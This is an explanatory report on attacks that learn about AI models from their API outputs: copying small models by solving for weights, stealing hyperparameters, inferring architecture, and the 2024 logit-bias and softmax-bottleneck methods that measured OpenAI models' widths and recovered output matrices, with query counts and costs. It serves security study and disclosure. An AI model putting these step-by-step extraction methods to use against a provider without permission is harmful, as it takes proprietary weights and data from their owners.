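# Model inversion and architecture inference: what attackers can learn from a generative AI model's outputs

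## What a model's outputs can reveal, and the terms used for it

Companies such as OpenAI and Google sell access to their generative AI models over the internet and keep the models on their own servers. A customer sends a prompt through an API (application programming interface) and gets back text, sometimes with probabilities attached, but never sees the model's code, design or weights (the numbers set during training). Security researchers call this black-box access. Since 2016, outsiders with only this access have estimated how big a model is, recovered some of its weights, reconstructed passages of its training text and other people's prompts, and trained rival models.

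### How a language model produces a token

Most of these cases concern language models built on the transformer, a neural-network design from 2017. These models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists vocabulary sizes of 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA models and about 100,000 for GPT-4.

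The model first replaces each token of the prompt with a vector, a list of d numbers. The vectors then pass through L layers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens to each vector, does further arithmetic on it, and leaves its length unchanged. The length d is the model's width, or hidden dimension, and the number of layers L is its depth. In the LLaMA family, the width ranges from 4,096 to 8,192.

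To predict the next token, the model needs only the vector that leaves the last layer at the last position in the text, the hidden vector h. It multiplies h by the output matrix W, which has d columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary:

z = Wh

The result z holds one raw score, or logit, per token. In papers, W is also called the unembedding, softmax or embedding projection matrix. In the smallest LLaMA model, W has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, for a total of about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the model's seven billion.

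A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here τ is the temperature, a setting that many APIs let the customer choose. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9% at τ = 1, and would flatten to about 51%, 31% and 19% at τ = 2. The model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again for the next one.

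APIs that report probabilities usually report their logarithms. In the example at τ = 1, the log-probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which are the original logits with the same amount subtracted from each. In general, softmax discards any shift common to all the logits but preserves the differences between them, so a customer who can read the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary knows almost as much as one who can read the logits.

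A LLaMA model with a width of 4,096 computes its 32,000 logits from the 4,096 entries of h, always with the same matrix. However many prompts a customer sends, the resulting logit vectors have rank at most d, the model's width, meaning that they span at most d dimensions. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) illustrates this with a toy model of width one and a vocabulary of three. Every prompt gives a point in three-dimensional space, and all the points fall on one line. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck, and in 2024 two teams used it to measure the width of an OpenAI model.

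The parameter count P is the total number of learned weights in all the layers, including the output matrix. Width and depth together largely determine P, except in mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a layer contains several alternative sub-networks, called "experts", and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. The memory needed to run such a model depends on the total parameter count, while the computation per token depends mostly on the much smaller number of parameters active for that token.

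### What developers keep secret, and why

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer trained to predict the next token and then fine-tuned with human feedback. It omits the model's size, further details of its architecture, and specifics about the hardware, computing power and make-up of the training data. OpenAI attributed these omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI also said it planned to share technical details with more outside parties, who could advise on how to weigh those two concerns against the scientific value of openness.

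Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that OpenAI's secrecy was mainly about competition, and that safety would become an important reason later, as models grew more capable of harm. Google also kept details of the size and architecture of PaLM 2, its main language model that year, "withheld from external publication", as quoted by Carlini and colleagues.

The competitive reason is plausible because width, depth and parameter count largely determine what a model costs to run, which a rival would like to know. The strength of the safety reason depends on what leaks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that an attacker who has learned a model's weights and architecture can go on to stronger attacks that require knowledge of its internals. This is a serious argument for guarding the weights, but a much weaker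 one for guarding the width alone. Carlini and colleagues claim only that learning even the whole output matrix makes a model slightly less of a black box.

Finlayson and colleagues argue that customers could use the same mathematics to check which model an API is actually serving, or whether the provider has changed it without notice. They would rather providers treated the leak as a feature than patched it.

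### Five attacks and what each recovers

Architecture inference means estimating a model's design, such as its width, depth or parameter count, from its outputs or response times. A successful attacker learns a few numbers, which are not enough to run the model.

Model extraction is an attempt to obtain a model's weights or a working copy of its behaviour. The research literature separates two goals, accuracy and fidelity. A copy has good accuracy if it performs as well as the original on some kind of task, and good fidelity if it gives the same output on every input. NIST reports that exact extraction is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent copy is, in general, computationally infeasible. Exact extraction is impossible partly because different sets of weights can produce identical outputs, so no number of queries can distinguish them. These results apply to whole networks,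 but an attacker may be satisfied with recovering one matrix.

Model inversion recovers data from a model's outputs. *PrivacyRaven* (2021), an account by the security firm Trail of Bits of its testing tool, explains the name with the example of a model that takes a photograph of a face and returns scores for different emotions. The attacker collects face photographs from public websites and trains a second model to do the inverse, turning scores into a face. That face may be only a likeness. NIST notes that the classic attacks reconstruct a typical member of a class, which is similar to the training images but does not reproduce any of them. The term also covers recovering the inputs that users supply when they run a model. *Input Extraction*, part of a guide from the American research organisation RAND, treats "input extraction" and "model inversion" as the same thing. For language models,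 the data that attackers could recover are passages of training text and hidden prompts.

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The answer alone can be damaging. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, proof that someone's record was in the training set reveals that they have the disease. One simple test works because training reduces a model's prediction error, or loss, on the examples it learns from. The attacker measures the loss on the record and guesses "member" if the loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on the training data.

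Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers lawfully and routinely distill their own large models into small, cheap ones, but distilling another company's model without permission is disputed. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in ten other countries gives the example of an insurer that built a model to quote prices. A competitor who sends the model enough queries can build a replica without paying for the development. The competitor does not need to know the original's design, and the replica can have a different one.

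These categories partly overlap. NIST classifies the discovery of a model's architecture as model extraction. MITRE's *Extract AI Model*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an attacker who collects a model's outputs and trains a copy on them. This is the same as unauthorised distillation. This report treats architecture inference separately because estimating a model's width has very different consequences from obtaining a working copy.

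"Model inversion" is the more troublesome term. Popular writing sometimes stretches it to cover anything an attacker learns about the model itself, including its architecture. cph-sec's *Model Inversion Attack*, a set of online security notes, applies the name to building a functional copy of a model whose architecture is unknown. More formal texts can also be inconsistent. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) gives the usual definition, inferring aspects of the training data, but then explains under the same heading how to solve for the weights of a regression. RAND's entry on inputs also includes reverse engineering of a model's decision-making.

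The standard references agree that inversion targets a model's training data. NIST treats it as a form of data reconstruction. MITRE's *Invert AI Model* defines it as reconstructing training data from the confidence scores an API returns, and MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* lists inversion separately from membership inference and extraction. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes the same distinction, dividing the field into attacks that go from a model to its data and attacks that go from one model to another, which include architecture inference.

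The distinction between model inversion and model extraction matters because the defences differ. Differential privacy, a family of training methods that add calibrated noise, limits how much anyone can learn about a single training record. According to NIST, it protects against data reconstruction and membership inference but does not guarantee protection against model extraction. An organisation that asks a supplier about "inversion" when it means extraction may get a reassuring answer that doesn't address its concern.

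### Levels of access

What an attacker can recover depends heavily on what the API returns. The table lists levels of access from most to least revealing.

| Level of access | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|
| All logits | A raw score for every token in the vocabulary, at each step |
| Top log-probabilities with logit bias | Log-probabilities of the few likeliest tokens, plus a control that raises or lowers the score of chosen tokens |
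| One log-probability | The log-probability of the token the model picked |
| Token rankings | The order of the likeliest tokens, without numbers |
| Text alone | The answer |
| Timing alone | How long the answer, or each piece of it, took to arrive |

The top level, access to full outputs, is useful for explaining the method. Carlini and colleagues develop their method on it first, but in 2024 they knew of no commercial model that offered it. Full outputs are large to send, and Finlayson and colleagues suspect that providers also feared misuse, since a complete set of probabilities is useful for distillation.

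The second level reveals nearly as much as the first. OpenAI's API let customers add a bias of −100 to 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Enough bias pushes an unlikely token into the top five, and because the customer knows how much they added, they can calculate the token's original probability. They can then work through the vocabulary in batches to rebuild the entire probability vector. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this takes 20,000 to 25,000 calls for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens when each reply includes five log-probabilities. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the 2024 attacks.

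Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that by July 2026 most commercial providers had removed the bias control and reduced the log-probabilities they return to one per output token. An attacker with this access learns about a token only when the model chooses it. Raising the temperature helps because the model then chooses unlikely tokens more often.

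A ranking shows that one logit exceeds another, but not by how much. If the API still accepts a logit bias, however, the attacker can raise a token's score until it overtakes the leader, and the bias required equals the gap between the two. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that recovering a complete vector this way takes about 800,000 calls, some thirty to forty times as many as with log-probabilities.

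An attacker who sees only text can estimate token probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each token appears. A thousand repetitions would give the probability of the 67% token in the earlier example to within about three percentage points. The method is impractical for rare tokens, since a token with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million tries. Distillation requires only text, and text has also been enough to recover memorised training data. A provider that removes every number from its API's output therefore makes the model's width much harder to measure but does not prevent either of those attacks.

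Timing is at the bottom of the table because it contains no part of the model's answer. It is a side channel, like the size of data packets or the behaviour of hardware, and may be all that an eavesdropper on an encrypted connection can observe. A customer with any other level of access can also measure it. Carlini and colleagues deliberately left timing out of their analysis, but Ellis and colleagues measure how long a model takes to return its first token. This delay grows with the depth of the network and the length of the prompt, and they point out that a provider cannot easily hide it.

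## Early attacks that copied small models and guessed their design

In 2016, companies such as Amazon, Google and BigML offered machine learning as a service. A customer uploaded a table of data, the service trained a model on it, and on some platforms the customer could then charge other people for predictions. Google's minimum price was 50 cents per thousand predictions. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that a buyer could often reconstruct such a model for a few cents.

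### Solving for the weights

The simplest target was logistic regression, which estimates the probability p of a yes-or-no outcome, such as a loan default, from n numbers called features. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Anyone who sees p can undo the squeezing:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

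The left side is called the log-odds. Each query gives the attacker one linear equation in n + 1 unknowns (the n weights and b), so n + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them.

Suppose a model has two features, with weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = 0.5. For the input (0, 0), the API returns 62.2%, whose log-odds are 0.5, which is b. For (1, 0), it returns 92.4%, or log-odds of 2.5, so the first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. For (0, 1), it returns 37.8%, or log-odds of −0.5, so the second weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, and the attacker now has the whole model.

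Across their logistic regression tests, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, not on the amount of training data, so if a service planned to recoup an expensive training run through prediction fees, its first customer could copy the model. On Amazon's live service, they copied a model that recognised handwritten digits with 650 queries, in 70 seconds, for seven cents. The copy matched the original on every input they tried. The researchers had trained the target models themselves, in their own accounts.

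The method also worked on small neural networks, although the equations were no longer linear and the attacker had to fit the weights numerically. For a network with 2,225 unknowns, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests, required a different method. The confidence score often identifies the branch where an input ended up, so the attacker can change one feature at a time and see when the score changes.

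Amazon had not fully documented how its service prepared the data or what type of model it used. Tramèr and colleagues guessed both, ran the extraction under each guess, and checked whether the resulting copy matched, which was a modest form of architecture inference.

Extraction can also help with model inversion. An earlier inversion attack on a face recogniser would have needed about 800,000 queries to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in its training data. Tramèr and colleagues copied the recogniser with 41,216 queries, ran the inversion on their copy, and got faces that looked the same as those from the original recogniser.

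Simple defences gave limited protection. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect, and rounding to two or three only weakened the attack. Returning just the predicted label meant that the attacker needed far more queries, but an average of 827 was still enough to copy a logistic regression model so that the copy agreed with the original more than 99% of the time. Differential privacy does not stop extraction either. For example, a training algorithm that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero reveals nothing about anyone in the data, but an attacker can still recover the weights.

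### Recovering a training setting

In *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, Wang and Gong (2018) tried to recover a hyperparameter, a setting the developer chooses before training. Many algorithms minimise the prediction error plus λ times a penalty on large weights, which keeps the model from fitting noise. The developer usually chooses the hyperparameter λ by training many times with different values, and this search often takes more computation than any other part of the job.

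Wang and Gong's observation is that a trained model sits at the minimum of this combined quantity, where the slope is zero. For a model with one weight and a squared penalty, setting the slope to zero gives

λw = Σ x(y − wx)

For two training examples, (x = 1, y = 2) and (x = 2, y = 4), a weight of 2 would fit perfectly. If the service instead returns w = 1.6, the errors are 0.4 and 0.8, and the sum on the right is 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.8 = 2, so λ = 2/1.6 = 1.25. A model with many weights gives many such equations for a single unknown, and the attacker chooses the λ that fits them best. For regression models, the estimates were off by less than one part in ten thousand.

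The attacker must know the training data and the algorithm, which rules out most outsiders, so the realistic attacker is a customer trying to avoid paying for the search for the regularization hyperparameter λ. Wang and Gong tested this on Amazon's service with a public banking dataset. They paid for a model trained on 3% of the data, extracted its weights with Tramèr and colleagues' method, solved for λ, and then paid for one training run on the full dataset. This cost $0.16 instead of $1.02 and reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

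### Guessing a network's design from its answers

An attacker must know the form of a model to write down the equations they need to solve. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, lists a known architecture as a requirement of this type of attack. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) examines whether an attacker can infer the architecture from the model's answers.

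They treated the question as an ordinary classification problem, with neural networks as the things to classify. They trained 10,000 small networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image set, and varied 12 attributes: eight of architecture, two of the training procedure and two of the training data. This took 40 days on one graphics processor. After dropping the weak networks and adding combinations of the rest, they had 11,282. They then sent the same 100 images to 5,000 of these networks and recorded the probability each network gave to each of the ten digits for each image. They trained a second network, the metamodel, to predict a network's 12 attributes from its 1,000 probabilities, and tested it on 1,000 networks that had not been used to train it.

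In a stronger version, they also adjusted the query images to make the answers as informative as possible. These images no longer looked like natural digits, so a provider would spot them more easily. The table gives the accuracy of both versions for some of the attributes.

| Attribute | Chance | Ordinary images | Optimised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling (shrinking the image between layers) | 50.0% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
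| Dropout (switching off random neurons in training) | 50.0% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
| Activation function, out of four | 25.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% |
| Number of convolutional layers: 2, 3 or 4 | 33.3% | 67.1% | 80.3% |
| Parameter count, in eight size bands | 12.5% | 41.7% | 45.2% |
| Training algorithm, out of three | 33.3% | 71.8% | 79.3% |
| Average of all 12 attributes | 34.9% | 73.4% | 80.1% |

Parameter count was among the hardest attributes to predict, and it is the one outsiders most want to know about today's models. But when the metamodel got a size or a number of layers wrong, it tended to pick a neighbouring value, which suggests that it had learned something about size.

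The attack's accuracy depended heavily on the form of the output. When the attacker saw only a ranking of the ten digits, without probabilities, average accuracy fell only to 69.7%. When the attacker saw just the most likely digit, it fell to 39.5%, barely above chance. The least likely digit was much more informative, at 54.4%, because good classifiers nearly all agree on the right answer and differ more in how they rank the other digits.

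The attack depends on having a collection of networks that resembles the target. When Oh and colleagues trained the metamodel on networks with two or three layers of each type and tested it on networks with four, it kept about 80% of its advantage over chance on the other attributes. In a test with 19 published networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they identified which of five design families a network belonged to 90.4% of the time, against 20% by chance. Knowing the family helped an attacker slightly. Doctored images aimed at the predicted family fooled the target 85.7% of the time, compared with 82.2% for images aimed at several families at once.

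The original method also needs the target's training data to train its comparison networks. *DREAM* (2023) proposed a version that drops this requirement. The need to train many comparison networks is harder to avoid. Oh and colleagues could train each of theirs in five minutes, but nobody can train thousands of frontier language models to classify another one.

### Accuracy and fidelity pull apart

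An attacker can also train a copy on the target's answers without knowing the target's design, using any convenient architecture. The copy can be judged by its accuracy, meaning how often it is right, or by its fidelity, meaning how often it matches the target. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) points out that these goals conflict whenever the target makes mistakes, because a faithful copy has to repeat them. An attacker who wants a free product needs accuracy, while one who wants to prepare attacks on the target needs fidelity, because an input that fools a close copy will usually fool the original too.

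Jagielski and colleagues needed few queries to train an accurate copy of a model. Using a dataset of photographed house numbers, they had the target label 250 images, supplemented these with unlabelled ones, and trained a copy that was 95.8% accurate, compared with 97.4% for the target.

There was a limit to the fidelity that training a copy could achieve. The researchers repeatedly trained copies on one target's answers to its own training images, changing only the random elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Agreement was about 93.4% on ordinary test images and about 60% on random noise. Even with every random seed fixed, tiny variations in the graphics hardware's arithmetic kept agreement at 93.7%. Training a copy therefore does not reliably reproduce the original function, even when the attacker has the exact training set. To get closer, the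 attacker has to recover the weights directly.

### Reading weights off the kinks

Direct recovery exploits a property of a common type of neuron, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The graph of a ReLU network's output is therefore made of flat pieces, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off.

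Suppose a network with one hidden layer contains the term 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 4) among many others. When the attacker moves the input across the boundary where this neuron switches on, the slope of the output changes by 3 × 2 = 6 in the x₁ direction and by 3 × (−1) = −3 in the x₂ direction. The other neurons contribute the same slope on both sides, so they cancel out of the difference. The ratio of the changes, 6 to −3, gives the ratio of the neuron's weights, 2 to −1. The attacker can then find the constant from the boundary's position. If the boundary passes through (3, 2), weights of 2 and −1 require a constant of −4.

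The attacker still doesn't know the neuron's scale or sign. The scale doesn't matter, since 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 4) and 6·ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 2), for example, are the same function. To find the sign, which determines the side of the kink where the neuron is active, the attacker needs further queries away from the kink, because a neuron that switches on from left to right makes the same kink as one that switches on from right to left.

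Milli and colleagues described this attack in 2019 for an attacker who can request the slopes, which some services revealed to explain their predictions. Jagielski and colleagues removed that requirement by estimating each slope from two ordinary queries with very slightly different inputs. They extracted a digit recogniser with 100,000 parameters using about 1.2 million queries, and the copy disagreed with the original on only two of 10,000 test images. They needed raw scores in 64-bit precision because the method subtracts nearly equal numbers.

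They also proved that no method can be efficient on every network. A network with as few as 30 neurons in its hidden layers can output zero everywhere except in one tiny region. If each input can take 256 values, finding that region could take about 10²⁴ queries. Practical attacks rely on trained networks not being built this way.

### How far exact extraction had got by 2026

Deeper networks are much harder to copy because kinks from all the layers appear mixed together, the attacker controls the inputs of later neurons only indirectly, and small errors in one layer grow in the next. Rolnick and Kording, and separately Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, worked on this problem in 2020. Carlini's group used methods from cryptanalysis, the study of breaking ciphers, to recover each layer in turn, but the work of finding the signs grew exponentially with the number of neurons. Canales-Martínez,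 Shamir and colleagues avoided this exponential growth in 2024 and reported success on a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters.

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) note in *Navigating the Deep* that the 2024 experiments behind that figure assumed the sizes of all the weights were already known, and recovered only the signs. In practice, the earlier method for recovering sizes had failed beyond the third layer. Liu and colleagues fixed several of its faults and carried out the first complete extraction of eight-layer networks. These had eight neurons per layer, and the largest had roughly 25,000 parameters, nearly all of them in the first layer. The copy was very close to the original on 73% of the input space. The attacker still had to know the architecture, be able to choose any input, and receive unprocessed 64-bit outputs.

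Work in 2026 relaxed some of these conditions one at a time. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, combined all of a network's outputs instead of using just one, which made the estimates more robust at lower numerical precision, particularly at 32 bits. *Normal Alignment* (2026) improved the recovery of signs when the API returns only a label, in experiments on images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, had privileged access to the target's internals but recovered none of the neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest ReLU network. They recovered 51 to 57 with Leaky ReLU, a variant that lets some of the negative signal through. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026) still judged these attacks inapplicable to its test models, larger image networks running at 16 bits.

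### Why production language models are out of reach

Carlini and colleagues give five reasons why this line of work does not scale to the language models that companies sell:

1. Language models take tokens as input. An attacker can nudge a pixel by a millionth, but there is nothing a millionth of the way from one word to the next, so they cannot estimate slopes in this way.
2. The models use activation functions other than ReLU, and the method depends on ReLU's kinks.
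3. They contain components that the attacks cannot handle, such as attention, which mixes information between tokens, and layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors.
4. They are larger by orders of magnitude. The smallest LLaMA model has about 280,000 times as many parameters as the largest eight-neuron network that Liu and colleagues extracted.
5. Their APIs return outputs of limited precision.

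The 2026 work on lower precision weakens only the fifth reason. Carlini and colleagues avoided the obstacles by starting from the output end of the network, where the last layer is a plain matrix multiplication.

### A proof for low-rank language models

Liu and Moitra (2024) prove in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* that an efficient algorithm can copy any language model whose output distribution has low rank.

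Rank here describes a table with a column for every possible opening of a text and a row for every possible whole continuation, where each entry is the probability of that continuation given that opening. The model has rank S if the table has rank at most S wherever one splits the text. The standard example is the hidden Markov model, an older type of language model that moves at random between S hidden states and emits symbols according to its current state. With two states, the probabilities of all continuations are always a mix of the same two lists, and the opening determines only the proportions. An attacker who learns the lists and how each new symbol changes the proportions has learned the model.

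The theorem assumes the attacker can make what Liu and Moitra call conditional queries, in which the attacker chooses any opening and receives one random continuation drawn from the model, without seeing any probabilities. The number of queries and the running time grow only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size, the text length and the desired precision. Earlier work had achieved this only for a restricted class of low-rank models. The main difficulty was that small errors multiply with each symbol generated. Liu and Moitra contain these errors by solving a correction problem at every step.

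The theorem requires the probabilities of entire continuations to have low rank, so low-rank logits alone do not show that it covers today's language models. The softmax bottleneck limits only the rank of the next-token scores, and applying softmax to low-rank scores does not guarantee low-rank continuation probabilities. The number of queries also grows polynomially with vocabulary size, which for 100,000 tokens can still mean far more queries than anyone could pay for.

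## How researchers measured the width of OpenAI's models in 2024

In March 2024, two teams reported the same weakness in the APIs of commercial language models, which they had found independently. Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, measured the width of five OpenAI models and copied the output matrix of two of them. Finlayson and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, estimated the width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo.

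Carlini and colleagues thought of the method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on the APIs available at the time. They built a proof of concept in November, warned the affected companies in December, and waited the standard 90 days before publishing.

### Why the outputs reveal the width

Since z = Wh, every set of logits is a mixture of the d columns of the output matrix W, and the entries of the hidden vector h set the proportions. A toy model shows what follows. It has four tokens and a width of 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three prompts produce these results:

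| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 1) |
| Second | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, −1) |
| Third | (2, 3) | (2, 3, 5, −1) |

The third set of logits is twice the first plus three times the second. An attacker can check this from the right-hand column without knowing W or the hidden vectors. Any further prompt would also produce a weighted sum of the first two sets. Each set contains four numbers, but the sets vary in only two independent directions, so the width is 2.

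For a real model, the attacker sends n prompts and puts the n sets of logits side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. If H is the matrix of the n hidden vectors, then

Q = WH

Q has rank at most d, because the rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either factor. It has rank exactly d if W and H both do. H could have lower rank if the hidden vectors produced by the prompts did not span all d dimensions, and W could if some of its columns were linear combinations of the others, but Carlini and colleagues consider both very unlikely in large models.

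The attacker has to collect more than d outputs, because n outputs cannot have a rank above n. Each output needs to cover only slightly more than d tokens rather than the whole vocabulary, just as the first three tokens of the toy model would still give a rank of 2. For a model with 100,000 tokens and a width of about 4,000, measuring the width this way takes less than a twentieth of the data in complete outputs.

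### Counting directions in rounded numbers

Computers round the numbers they store, so an output is never an exact mixture of earlier ones. A strict count of independent directions would equal the number of outputs. Both teams therefore used the singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that breaks a matrix into perpendicular directions and assigns each a strength, called its singular value. Without rounding, the rank is the number of singular values above zero.

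The toy model's three outputs have singular values of 6.48, 1.73 and 0. If the API returned 2.01 instead of 2 for the first number of the third output, the singular values would be about 6.48, 1.73 and 0.002. None is zero any more, but the second is about 800 times the third, while the first is less than four times the second. Carlini and colleagues find the largest ratio between neighbouring values and take the number of values up to that point as the width.

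They first tried this on models whose widths were public.

| Model | True width | Measured width |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

GPT-2 Small was an exception because of a property of the model itself. Carlini and colleagues examined its hidden vectors directly over 10,000 queries and found that, at the model's default precision, they varied in only 757 directions. At 64-bit precision, all 768 directions appeared, but the last dozen or so were much weaker than the rest. The attack measures the width a model effectively uses, which can be less than its designed width.

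Storing the weights at lower precision, as providers often do to save memory, does not affect the measurement. Carlini and colleagues found the same width for LLaMA 7B at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

An attacker can also tell from the outputs whether the model applies LayerNorm or RMSNorm, two common normalisation steps, just before the output matrix. Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm shifts each hidden vector so that its entries average zero, which removes one dimension. LayerNorm usually then adds a fixed vector that hides the missing dimension, but an attacker can cancel this vector by subtracting the average of all the outputs. The measured width then falls by one if the model uses LayerNorm. Carlini and colleagues saw this drop in OpenAI's ada and babbage models.

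### From a few log-probabilities to a full set of logits

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only five tokens at a time, but customers could use the logit bias to work out the rest.

Take three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, and add a bias of 10 to the last. The API now returns a log-probability of about −0.0005 for the third token and −8.0005 for the first. The third is 8 higher with a bias of 10, so without the bias it must be 2 lower, which is correct. The method works because softmax subtracts the same amount from every token's score, and this amount disappears when the attacker compares two tokens in the same reply. In general, if R is a reference token, B is the bias on token i, and y stands for the log-probabilities returned, then

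zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Each reply gives five log-probabilities, one for the reference token and four for new tokens. Both teams also found a formula that needs no reference token, which allows five new tokens per call, but it is numerically unstable. A large bias pushes the combined probability of the five tokens so close to 1 that the calculation depends on a tiny difference between nearly equal numbers.

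Carlini and colleagues then asked how much information a provider would have to remove from its API's responses to stop the reconstruction. They tested APIs that returned progressively less and measured in bits how precisely they could recover each logit, where each extra bit halves the error.

| What the API offers, besides logit bias | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|
| Five log-probabilities, one used as reference | 23.0 | 0.25 |
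| Five log-probabilities, no reference | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| One log-probability, with bias limited to 0 or −1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| No log-probabilities, simplest search | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| No log-probabilities, best search | 18.0 | 3.7 |

The third row is the most surprising, because the attacker sees only the most likely token's probability and cannot raise any other token's score. The attacker can still lower a token's score, which makes all the others more likely. In the example with logits 2, 1 and 0, lowering the second token's logit by 1 raises the first token's probability from 66.5% to 78.7%. The attacker can calculate from this rise that the second token's original probability was 24%.

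When the API returns no log-probabilities, the attacker varies the bias until the model switches from one token to another. The best version of this search changes the biases of many tokens at once, so that each reply rules out many combinations of logits. Carlini and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions about how logits are distributed, any method needs at least about half as many queries as this search.

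Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API did not always give the same answer to the same query, perhaps because several copies of the model ran on slightly different hardware. To avoid mixing numbers from different copies, they left two tokens unbiased in every query. The difference between those two tokens' log-probabilities does not depend on the bias applied to other tokens, so they could use it to identify which copy had answered.

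Before looking for the rank, the attacker has to centre the log-probabilities by subtracting each set's average from every value in the set. Softmax subtracts a different amount from the logits for each prompt, which can add one direction, (1, 1, 1, 1) in the toy model, that does not come from W. The toy model's three sets of log-probabilities are independent of each other, so an attacker who used them without centring would measure a width of 3. Centring removes the extra direction and gives (0.25, −0.75, 0.25, 0.25), (−0.25, 0.75, 0.75, −1.25) and (−0.25, 0.75, 2.75, −3.25), where the third is again twice the first plus three times the second.

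### Recovering the output matrix

The same data give the attacker a version of W. In the toy model, the first two outputs placed side by side are exactly W, but only because their hidden vectors happened to be (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the hidden vectors had been (1, 1) and (0, 1), the outputs would have been (1, 1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1, −1), which together form W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix G. The attacker cannot tell whether the matrix they have is W itself, because both matrices can produce the same logits if the hidden vectors change to match.

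For a real model, singular value decomposition gives a more accurate result than stacking outputs, but the attacker still obtains only WG, where G is an unknown d × d matrix. Carlini and colleagues prove that no number of queries can remove this ambiguity completely, because a second transformer with a different output matrix could always give identical answers.

An attacker can narrow down the possibilities for W. Normalisation gives all the hidden vectors nearly the same length, so they lie close to a sphere, which W turns into an ellipsoid. An attacker who fits the ellipsoid's shape learns W up to a rotation or reflection, which leaves about half as many unknown numbers. But the fit involves about 525,000 unknowns for a model only 1,024 wide, and the computing time can grow with the sixth power of the width. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated it only on Pythia-14M, a very small model.

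An attacker may also be able to determine W if the provider stores each weight in 4 or 8 bits, because just one of the infinitely many candidate matrices should then contain only permitted values. Finding that matrix is a type of problem believed to be intractable in general, though particular cases may be easier.

### What the teams learned about OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five models that were available on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that the widths they measured were exactly right for all five.

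| Model | Width | Cost of width | Cost of output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

For ada and babbage, the researchers extracted the whole matrix and compared it with the real one after choosing the best possible G. The typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In their tests on public models, a random matrix was off by about 0.02. To protect the weights, they did not extract the other three matrices, and they deleted the data they had collected.

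OpenAI had retired ada, babbage and babbage-002 by the time of publication, so their widths were no longer sensitive. The company asked the researchers not to publish the width of the gpt-3.5-turbo models, and they agreed.

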